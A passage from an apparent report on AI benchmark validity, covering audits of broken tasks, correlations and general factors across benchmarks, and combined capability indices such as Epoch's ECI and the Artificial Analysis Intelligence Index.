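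8. Explain why the tasks and scoring support the claims, and how the benchmark differs from similar ones.

They report that nearly every paper fell short in at least one area, which is unsurprising given the number of requirements. They don't expect every benchmark to meet all of them, but they ask authors to publish the completed checklist and explain any skipped items, so that readers can decide whether the gaps matter for their purposes.

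### An audit of the tasks themselves

A benchmark can have many broken tasks even if its paper describes it well. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to look for such tasks. They audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The benchmarks were ones that at least two of five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax) had cited in recent release reports, plus new ones from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

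For each task, the agent read the instructions, the reference answer and any accompanying tests or software. It then considered whether most of five experienced people, given only the instructions, would produce work that the scoring accepts. The agent recorded a major problem if they almost certainly couldn't know what to do or if the scoring was wrong, and a minor problem if they could work out what to do with some effort. A task that was clear but very difficult counted as sound.

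One major problem was in a question from MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that combines images with questions. The question shows a painting of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of place it was made for. The answer key lists "royal palace", but the painting was made for a convent in Florence. A model that recognizes the work and answers "religious institution" loses the point.

The agent found major problems in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems varied from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. But the overall figure includes many benchmarks that developers don't use in their announcements. For 11 that came from developers' reports, the rate works out at 14%, or 442 of 3,151 tasks. These are the results for some well-known benchmarks:

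| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major problem | Only minor problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 60 | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 4.2% | 7.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 501 | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | 16.3% | 20.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 500 | 27.4% | 13.8% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 220 | 36.4% | 43.2% |

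The auditing agent makes mistakes too. People checked 56 of the major problems it had reported in developer-cited benchmarks and fully confirmed 73% of them. If that rate applies to all 11 of those benchmarks, about 10% of their tasks have a real major problem that the agent found. The agent also misses problems. It found 14 of the 21 that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently identified.

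The results also depend on what counts as broken. OpenAI's own audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken, far more than the 11.6% with major problems here. Including minor problems raises the 11.6% to 31%. The two audits may therefore agree about the benchmark's quality more than their headline figures suggest, although they didn't necessarily flag the same tasks.

Wang and colleagues then recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks flagged by a more thorough version of the audit, in which the auditing agent also read records of earlier attempts at each task. On SWE-bench Verified, removing every task with a major or minor problem raised the top score from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three entries kept their places, but some entries with closer scores changed order. EPAM's agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, went from two points ahead of Sonar's agent, running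 Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to half a point behind. Removing only the tasks with major problems left EPAM's agent ahead by 1.3 points.

Higher scores after the cleanup don't prove that the removed tasks were broken, since removing difficult tasks would also raise scores. An agent that sees a model fail might also be more likely to flag the task as broken. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that the models had passed many of the flagged tasks. People also reviewed 25 of the major problems that this version of the agent reported on SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 92%, so most of those flags were probably right.

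An audit of this kind costs about 60 cents per task, or a few hundred dollars for a benchmark of 500 tasks, so developers could easily afford to run one before publishing a score. But it would only show whether the tasks are clear and correctly marked. AIME had no major problems in 60 tasks, and it could still be a poor measure of reasoning in general.

### Can a flawed test still rank models?

A test with many errors may still rank models correctly. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks reject every correct answer, and two models would otherwise solve 80% and 70% of the tasks. They will score 72% and 63%, which are both too low but in the right order. The order can change if the errors affect the models differently. If the weaker model has memorized the wrong answers that the 100 broken tasks accept, it will score 73% and rank first. Broken tasks are therefore most worrying on old public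 benchmarks, where contamination is most likely.

A test can also be useful when its name is misleading. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on Lissitz and Samuelsen, educational testing researchers who argue that the evidence a test needs depends on its use. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict how well models answer linear algebra questions, people can use them for that purpose without agreeing on whether the problems measure reasoning or pattern recognition. Salaudeen and colleagues also say that training methods that improve results on several benchmarks tend to do so on new tasks. This supports using benchmarks to track progress, though it doesn't establish what any one of them measures.

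Wallach and colleagues respond to the objection that current evaluations "kind of work" by arguing that this is no longer good enough now that people use AI systems in so many real settings. Their argument is a reason to want better tests, but it isn't evidence that the current ones rank models incorrectly.

Another reply is that people can't agree on definitions of broad human abilities either. Philosophers and psychologists dispute what reasoning is, and education researchers dispute what mathematical reasoning is. Psychologists have worked on intelligence tests for more than a century and are still trying to improve their validity. It therefore seems harsh to count a contested definition against a benchmark, as Bean and colleagues do. By that standard, a test of finding routes on a map will look better than a test of harmlessness, even if the makers of the route test were no more careful.

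But researchers can still say which meaning of a disputed term they have chosen, and a fifth of the papers in the review didn't. The comparison with people is also limited. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam usually has many other skills that a doctor needs, because people acquire them together, but a language model may pass without them. Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving AI systems competency tests designed for people.

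The review by Bean and colleagues is also only indirect evidence about the scores in a launch announcement. It leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it weights obscure and famous tests equally. Its reviewers recorded what the papers reported, so a benchmark whose paper lacks a definition or a margin of error may still be good. If a developer cites a higher GPQA score as proof of better reasoning, the review is a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to conclude that the model's reasoning hasn't improved.

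Bean and colleagues also didn't test whether following their recommendations makes a benchmark more informative. Someone could test this by rating several benchmarks of the same ability against the checklist and seeing whether the higher-rated ones better predict how models perform on new tasks.

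## Whether benchmarks agree with one another

If most benchmarks put models in much the same order, it matters less which ones a developer reports. This is the main reply to critics who call the choice of benchmarks arbitrary, and results for recent models give it some support. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, which has the advantage that one outside firm runs every model under the same conditions. Its 12 benchmarks cover hard science questions, scientific coding, following instructions and, in four cases, tasks modeled on paid work. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, every pair of benchmarks had a positive rank correlation, and the average was 0.79. (A configuration is one model at one effort setting.)

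Even with a correlation of 0.79, two benchmarks will rank about one in five pairs of models in opposite orders if scores are normally distributed. Most of these pairs will have similar overall ability, so the reply is stronger when the gap between two models is large.

### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. The statistical counterpart is a general factor, one dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests.

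The simplest way to look for a common factor is principal component analysis. The researcher subtracts each test's average and divides by its standard deviation to put all tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. If there are p tests and every pair has a correlation of r, this sum weights all tests equally and explains a share (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the total variance. That share is about 8% for 12 uncorrelated tests and 81% for 12 tests with a correlation of 0.79, close to the 79.4% that Zhu found.

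Factor analysis, a more careful method, treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on the shared factors and a part specific to the test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis has no such specific part, so a quirk of one test's wording or answer format can end up in the estimate of ability. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more of the variation in the scores than expected from random data of the same size. In Zhu's data, only one factor passed.

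Earlier researchers disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues examined 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modeling (predicting the next word). But the average correlation between the tasks was 0.56, which implies that a single component would have explained at least 57% of the variance. Their method spread this shared variance over three factors, whose correlations with one another ranged from 0.22 to 0.51. The three-factor model also fit the data poorly by the usual standards, as they expected with so few language models.

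Their results do show how a general factor can hide a trade-off. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modeling (−0.50). A developer that reported only one kind of test would have given a misleading picture of the training's effects.

Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a few dimensions could describe the performance of about 100 public models. According to Kearns, the first dimension explained about 80% of the variance across seven benchmarks, and the first three explained 96.7%. Ruan also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents from simpler, non-agent tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that a single factor explained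 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

The count still depends on the rule for keeping factors. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors among 44 benchmarks, using a more lenient rule than parallel analysis. But a large first dimension appears in nearly all this work. (The next section covers scales that turn it into a single capability score.)

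### Predicting some benchmarks from others

If benchmarks largely repeat one another, a few of them should be enough to predict the rest. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, tested this on several tables of published scores. The main method rates a selection by taking each benchmark's correlation with the most similar selected benchmark and adding these up. Starting from an empty selection, it repeatedly adds the benchmark that raises this total most. The total is submodular, meaning that each addition helps less as the selection grows. A second chemistry test, for example, adds little once the first is included. For such totals, this procedure always reaches at least 63% of the best possible value.

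The method always picked the same five of MMLU's 57 subjects. Professional psychology was the best predictor of 27 other subjects, a miscellaneous category of 21, and elementary mathematics of four. The method picked the last two, college mathematics and abstract algebra, because the first three predicted them badly.

Smola then predicted the remaining scores of models that had played no part in the selection. In this table, 100% would mean perfect predictions and 0% would mean predictions no better than each benchmark's average:

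| Table of scores | Models | Benchmarks | Variance predicted from five chosen benchmarks | From five random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | 92% | 89% |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 | 56 | 77% | 74% |
| Nine merged leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 61% | 56% |
| Developers' papers and model cards | 83 | 49 | 5% | 12% |

Five random MMLU subjects predict the others almost as well as five carefully chosen ones, so an arbitrary choice of subjects would do little harm. But all 57 subjects use the same multiple-choice format, and two components account for 90% of the variance in their scores. The merged leaderboards are more varied. It takes eight components to account for 90% of the variance in their scores, and five benchmarks leave about 40% of it unexplained. Even these leaderboards list some MMLU subjects as separate benchmarks, which makes the scores easier to predict.

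The last row uses the scores most like those in launch announcements, and its predictions were nearly useless. Two-thirds of the scores were missing, which left too little overlap to estimate the correlations, so the result doesn't show that the benchmarks disagree. Careful selection also lost its advantage over random selection on the merged leaderboards when Smola used only a tenth of the models to estimate correlations. Still, nobody can use developers' published scores alone to fill in the results they left out.

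Smola also found that predictions were usually less accurate for model families absent from the earlier data. When the selection was made without considering one type of task, it predicted performance on that type no better than a random selection did. Agreement among existing benchmarks is therefore only weak evidence about performance on a new kind of task.

### Tests with the same label

A high average correlation among reasoning tests doesn't show whether they agree because they all measure reasoning. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) addressed this question in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest study of its kind, which covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models.

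They adapted a method that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed for psychology in 1959. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, such as shyness and ambition, each measured by a questionnaire and by ratings from friends. Convergent validity requires the two measures of shyness to agree even though the methods differ. Discriminant validity requires them to agree more than the shyness and ambition questionnaires do, since those share only a method.

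Benchmarks don't fit this design neatly, because nobody has measured every skill in every format and there are hardly any benchmarks of proven validity to compare a new one with. Desai and colleagues therefore compared groups of benchmarks. They grouped benchmarks with similar purposes, as described in the papers that introduced them, under four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels, such as bias and refusal.

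The analysis covered 48 benchmarks. It excluded four others on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four more on which answer formats had distorted the rankings. One of the latter four, bAbI, included 52 questions whose correct answer was two words long, although the instructions asked for one word. Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong.

Apart from summarization, which was distinct, capability tests with the same label agreed with one another, but no more than with tests under other labels. The difference between the average correlations rounded to 0.00. A model's rank on a knowledge test therefore predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as its rank on another reasoning test would have.

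The average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety tests than for capability tests, and many pairs of refusal tests or bias tests had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore report a good result on one bias test when another would have shown a poor one. A word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that these tests are badly made.

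One pair of safety labels, refusal and over-refusal, did separate clearly. Models score well on refusal tests by turning down harmful requests, and on over-refusal tests by answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.42, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

### Comparing models answer by answer

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even if the models succeed and fail on them in different ways, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. The simplest version gives the probability of a correct answer as

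P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the ability of the model and b is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%. The method looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the full table of right and wrong answers.

More complex versions account for more properties of each question. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe one that also estimates how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability, which helps to identify the most informative questions. Kearns describes another that allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

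For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them in two ways. One gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure different abilities, separate estimates should predict better:

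| Pair of tests | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| One knowledge test and one reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal test and one over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Two reasoning tests needed separate abilities more than a knowledge test and a reasoning test did. This fits the correlations, but the method assumes that each benchmark measures only one ability, which probably isn't true of all of them. The method also covers only the 37 benchmarks whose answers are either right or wrong.

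Reasoning tests may also resemble knowledge tests because of how the models had to answer. Desai and colleagues limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens and asked for only the final answer on MATH, so most models had no room to work through a problem. Under these conditions, a reasoning test may measure recall more than it otherwise would.

### The effect of format

Campbell and Fiske also warned that two tests may agree because they share a method. To check for this, Desai and colleagues examined whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicted the correlation between any two of the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The formats were multiple choice, short answers matched to a key, and free answers judged by another AI model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they distinguished only between tests with and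 without an AI judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label had no positive effect.

These figures probably overstate the role of format. In this group, every test with an AI judge is a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests have an AI judge, so any effect of the judge is very hard to separate from the difference between refusal and reasoning or comprehension. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, whose model rankings were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from the other refusal tests. This suggests that format has an effect, but the evidence comes from only one test.

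The results for bias tests are more convincing. Several of these tests report separate scores for gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, a model's gender scores on two different tests should agree more than its gender and race scores on the same test. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores on the same test than between scores for the same type of bias on different tests.

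### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a well-known bias test that asks questions about short descriptions of people. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined from the passage. A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

Burnell and colleagues found that scores on BBQ, a bias test, correlated with scores on mathematics and other reasoning tasks. Desai and colleagues tested this by comparing BBQ's average correlation with reasoning tests to its average correlation with other bias tests, ignoring the sign of the correlations. The average correlation with reasoning tests was higher by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). As a check, they ran the same comparison on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, which clearly fit its own label better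 than any capability label they tried.

BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that Desai and colleagues found in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Higher accuracy may mean only that a model reasons better about what a passage does and doesn't establish. BBQ also produces a bias score, but developers report it less often.

Most of the 53 models were open-weight models well behind the frontier. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024 to check whether the results depended on older models. Both groups showed the BBQ result and the lack of distinction between capability labels. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests was wider among the newer models.

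### General gains and particular skills

When tests agree with one another, it is easier to support a claim of general improvement but harder to support a claim about a particular skill. If a new model scores higher than its predecessor on a reasoning test that correlates strongly with tests of knowledge, coding and office work, it has probably improved at those too. But the score is then little evidence that it has improved at reasoning in particular. To show that, the developer would need a larger gain on several reasoning tests than on other tests.

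Zhu found that the four benchmarks of paid work, which include GDPval and Terminal-Bench, correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another and did not form a separate factor. A company choosing a model for office work might therefore learn less from a separate "economic" score than its name suggests.

Yet there seem to be real differences between models beyond general ability, though they don't line up with the distinction between economic and academic tests. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other 11 benchmarks, first with one factor and then with three. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the benchmark's variance is 1. This improvement was small but statistically significant. It reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Three factors also helped predict the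 eight non-economic benchmarks.

A strong correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores isn't necessarily a flaw. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses an account of validity on which a test is valid if its scores relate to other measures as a theory predicts. Knowing more facts could well help a model reason, so a good theory might predict a high correlation. But someone would have to say in advance how high it should be. If the theory predicted that reasoning tests agree no more with one another than with knowledge tests, it would give little reason to treat reasoning as a separate ability.

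### Other explanations for the general factor

The general factor might reflect model size rather than ability, since larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns studied the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on BIG-Bench Hard, a test with 19 kinds of puzzle, including spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on different kinds of puzzle was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size accounts for some of the agreement but not most of it.

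Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model" to separate a language model's size from its ability. In it, size affects several capabilities, which in turn affect the scores, and each puzzle has its own error. Scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve, because they can't fall far below the level of guessing or rise above 100%. An ordinary factor analysis of the same data had produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. The new model produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size.

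The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). This suggests that using the curve, rather than including size, split up the dominant factor. Size also explained slightly less than half of the variation in that factor.

Kearns also tested how well each approach could predict the highest scores on a puzzle not used to estimate capabilities. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for Ruan's method and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single puzzle. But both predicted far better than size alone, so benchmark scores contain a lot of information about ability that size doesn't.

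Developers of leading models rarely publish their size, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Controlling for it reduced the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. A strong general factor therefore remained among models of similar age.

Neither adjustment shows that the general factor isn't real. Developers make models larger, and train newer ones with better methods, because this makes them more capable. If size causes general ability, removing its effect also removes some of the real improvement that benchmarks are meant to detect.

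Shared training data is harder to rule out as a reason that benchmark scores rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers optimize them for known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without a single underlying ability. Psychologists have a similar dispute about whether general intelligence in people is a real cause of test results or only a summary of many overlapping skills.

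For someone judging a new model, it may not matter whether the factor reflects a single ability or an overlapping set of useful skills. It would be more worrying if the factor partly measured how thoroughly a developer had prepared its model for tests in general. Correlations can't show whether it does, because heavy preparation and high ability would both raise many scores at once. A later section covers experiments that give models equal preparation.

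Shared format can't explain all of the agreement. The puzzles Kearns used are all multiple choice, so format may have raised those correlations. But Zhu found strong correlations between academic questions and multi-step tasks done with software tools, even though their formats have little in common.

### Samples of weak and strong models

Correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Almost any two tests will rank a leading model above a tiny one, so a sample with both kinds will produce a high correlation, even if the tests rank the leading models differently.

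Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and an independent part specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then G/(G + S), where G is the variance of general ability and S is the variance of the specific part. For a correlation of 0.79, G must be about 3.8 times S. Among leading models whose general ability has half the standard deviation, G is a quarter as large and the correlation falls to 0.48. With a quarter of the standard deviation, the correlation is only 0.19, and the same two tests rank about 44% of pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with about 20% when the correlation is 0.79.

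Krakauer looked at whether agreement among four older tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the coding test HumanEval) changed over time. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation between tests was 0.90, and the first component explained 92% of the variance. For models released from September 2024 onward, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models had begun to specialize.

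That drop is weak evidence, because the later group has only four models. Random scores for four models on four tests would give a first component of about 60% on average. Leading models were also close to the maximum on some of these tests by then, so the remaining differences between their scores were mostly noise.

Sha and Zhao's comparison, described earlier, is better evidence because it covers many more models. The mathematics and story-reasoning tests they compared tended to agree across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard but disagree among models of similar size.

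Zhu's average of 0.79 comes from a sample that also covers a range of abilities. It includes some models at several effort settings, and more effort probably raises scores on many tests at once. The correlation among the best models could be much lower, but it is hard to measure with so few of them. Two unrelated tests will still show a rank correlation of 0.8 or more among five models about one time in 15.

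## Scales that combine many benchmarks

If a score reflects a model's general ability plus something specific to the test, combining many tests should cancel out much of the specific part. It should also reduce the effect of a developer's choice of tests, as long as the pool includes tests that the developer didn't choose. The main obstacle is missing scores, because in a plain average, a strong model with results only on very hard tests could rank below a weak model with results only on easy ones.

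*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by jointly estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Anson Ho and the paper's other authors work at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study. Epoch uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The method takes the logistic curve from item response theory and applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

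score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability.

Ho and colleagues put the capability of GPT-5 at 2.65 and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2.51. On a benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2, GPT-5 should score 79% and o3 73%. If the difficulty is 5, both should score below 1%, and if it is 0, both should score above 99%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a clear gap in scores or almost none, depending on the benchmark's difficulty. A steeper slope raises the largest possible gap between these two models, from seven points with a slope of 2 to 21 points with a slope of 6.

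Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, the machine-learning test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. For the same improvement, a developer that cited only ARC-AGI would show a gain more than twice as large as one that cited only WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues fitted these curves to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The fit can be used to compare two models even if they share no benchmark. If one was tested only on MMLU and the other only on GPQA Diamond, the fit can estimate how much harder GPQA Diamond is from the many other models tested on both. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope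 to 1. The ECI is instead scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14. It accepts that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, but says that using its own runs and outside leaderboards reduces the problem, because Epoch and the leaderboards publish results regardless of the outcome. Most of the 14 are also old tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, that can no longer raise a leading model's score much.

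Some selection remains, because when a model has scores at several effort settings, Epoch uses the highest one on each benchmark. Epoch does this to capture the best the model can do, but it gives models tested at more settings more chances to get a high score by luck.

### Removing benchmarks from the pool

Ho and colleagues' estimate of yearly progress doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. With all the benchmarks included, the capability of the best available models rose by 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then removed some benchmarks at random, refitted the scale and repeated this 100 times. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.64.

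The choice of period had a larger effect. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42 units a year.

Removing benchmarks at random also can't correct a bias that most of them share. Ho and colleagues think their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and a random subset will usually lean the same way.

The check concerns a trend over several years, which is easier to establish than the order of closely matched models. GPT-5 led o3 by 0.14 units, or about three months of progress, and the top ten models were all within about 0.2 units of one another. Small changes to the pool could easily reorder models with scores this close.

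The scale predicts METR's time horizons (covered in a later section) better than most single benchmarks do, which is one reason to think it measures something useful. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

### Strengths that one number hides

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score its estimated capability predicts. Ho and colleagues found patterns in the residuals, which would be random noise if one number described models completely. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

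They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. They also cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness".

A Claude model and a Gemini model with the same score on this scale could therefore each beat the other on tests that suit it. Epoch also publishes separate scores for some fields, which show some of these differences. For example, a model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

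A scale can also have several dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. It estimates that models have passed every group of people on the science axis, but that human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The extra dimensions make the results less stable. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates at which models would overtake people by a few months to years.

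### A test for selective reporting

Ho and colleagues also used their scale to look for signs that developers prepare for particular benchmarks or report only favorable ones. Either practice should make models look more capable on the benchmarks developers report than on others.

They counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it. They compared nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, with ten that none of the eight had reported. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. They estimated each model's capability separately from each group, and included one benchmark in both groups to put the two estimates on the same scale. They repeated the analysis with different shared benchmarks.

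Models' estimated capability was on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about a fifth of a year's progress (the study gives a sixth). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the study repeatedly split the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the result was not statistically significant.

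The test could have missed a large effect. An average p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 units implies that the gaps from random splits had a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 units if the p-values are two-sided, or 0.16 if they are one-sided. The true effect would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The test would probably have missed an effect of 0.2 units, which is as large as the spread of the top ten models.

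The test cannot detect preparation that helps every model equally, however large the gain. Suppose training on similar tasks made every model perform on the reported benchmarks as if it were 0.5 units more capable. Scores depend only on capability minus difficulty, so the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks would fall by 0.5 units and the estimated capabilities would stay the same.

The two groups also cover different skills. The reported benchmarks include several on coding and mathematics, while the unreported ones include tests of creative writing and of playing Factorio, a factory-building game. So even a significant gap between the groups might have reflected real strengths in the areas developers care about most. The result is some evidence against very large distortions in the late-2025 data, but it doesn't show that developers reported results evenly. Epoch AI mentions some evidence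 that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index would understate how far behind those models are.

### Pooling only what developers report

Lin and Lin applied a similar method to a harder case, in which every score comes from a developer. Only 10.3% of the cells in their table of 148 benchmarks contain a score. They asked whether all these scores predict a model's results on other benchmarks better than a careful selection of ten benchmarks from an older version of the Artificial Analysis index.

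To make the test fair, whole families of related benchmarks were held back, and both predictions used the same models. Using the full pool instead of the ten selected benchmarks raised the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders from 0.804 to 0.839 among models with at least three scores on the selected benchmarks. In a larger sample, it rose from 0.765 to 0.802. Both gains were modest but statistically significant. When standardized scores were averaged without adjusting for difficulty, the gains were smaller and not significant.

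Smola's predictions from developers' scores, described in the previous section, were nearly useless, but Smola tried to predict exact scores from just five benchmarks. Lin and Lin predicted only the order of models and used whatever scores were available for each model.

A larger pool may help partly by making up for scores that aren't comparable. Lin and Lin removed 38 benchmarks because of unresolved differences in how developers had run them. With the same models and targets, this raised the correlation for the selected benchmarks from 0.743 to 0.791, almost as high as the 0.794 reached by adding the rest of the pool without removing any. After the removal, the full pool's remaining advantage was no longer statistically significant.

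A large pool is also likely to contain near-duplicates. Sharing weight among similar benchmarks makes a ranking less sensitive to copies, as an earlier section explained, but that result assumes that every model with a score on the original also has one on each copy. When only a quarter of those models had a score on each copy, the ranking shifted by an average of 0.76 places with shared weight and 0.68 with equal weighting.

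This happens because an original benchmark and its four copies each get a fifth of the weight for a skill. If a model has a score only on the original, that skill counts for a fifth of its intended weight. Lin and Lin cut the average shift to 0.15 places by calculating the weights separately for each model from the benchmarks it had reported.

None of this recovers the results that developers withheld. Lin and Lin could check their predictions only against published scores, and they acknowledge that unpublished scores may follow a different pattern. If a developer publishes only its best results, a statistical model that treats the others as missing by chance will overestimate the language model's capability.

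A developer can also choose all the benchmarks that a scale combines. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's own version of the ECI uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

### An index with weights set by hand

Artificial Analysis avoids most of the missing-data problem by running the tests itself, which lets it use a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. The firm chooses the tests and sets the weights instead of estimating them from the scores. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on October 27, gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

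| Category | Test | Weight | Private questions or answers | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | No | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
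| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Yes | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Yes | Claude Opus 5.5 |
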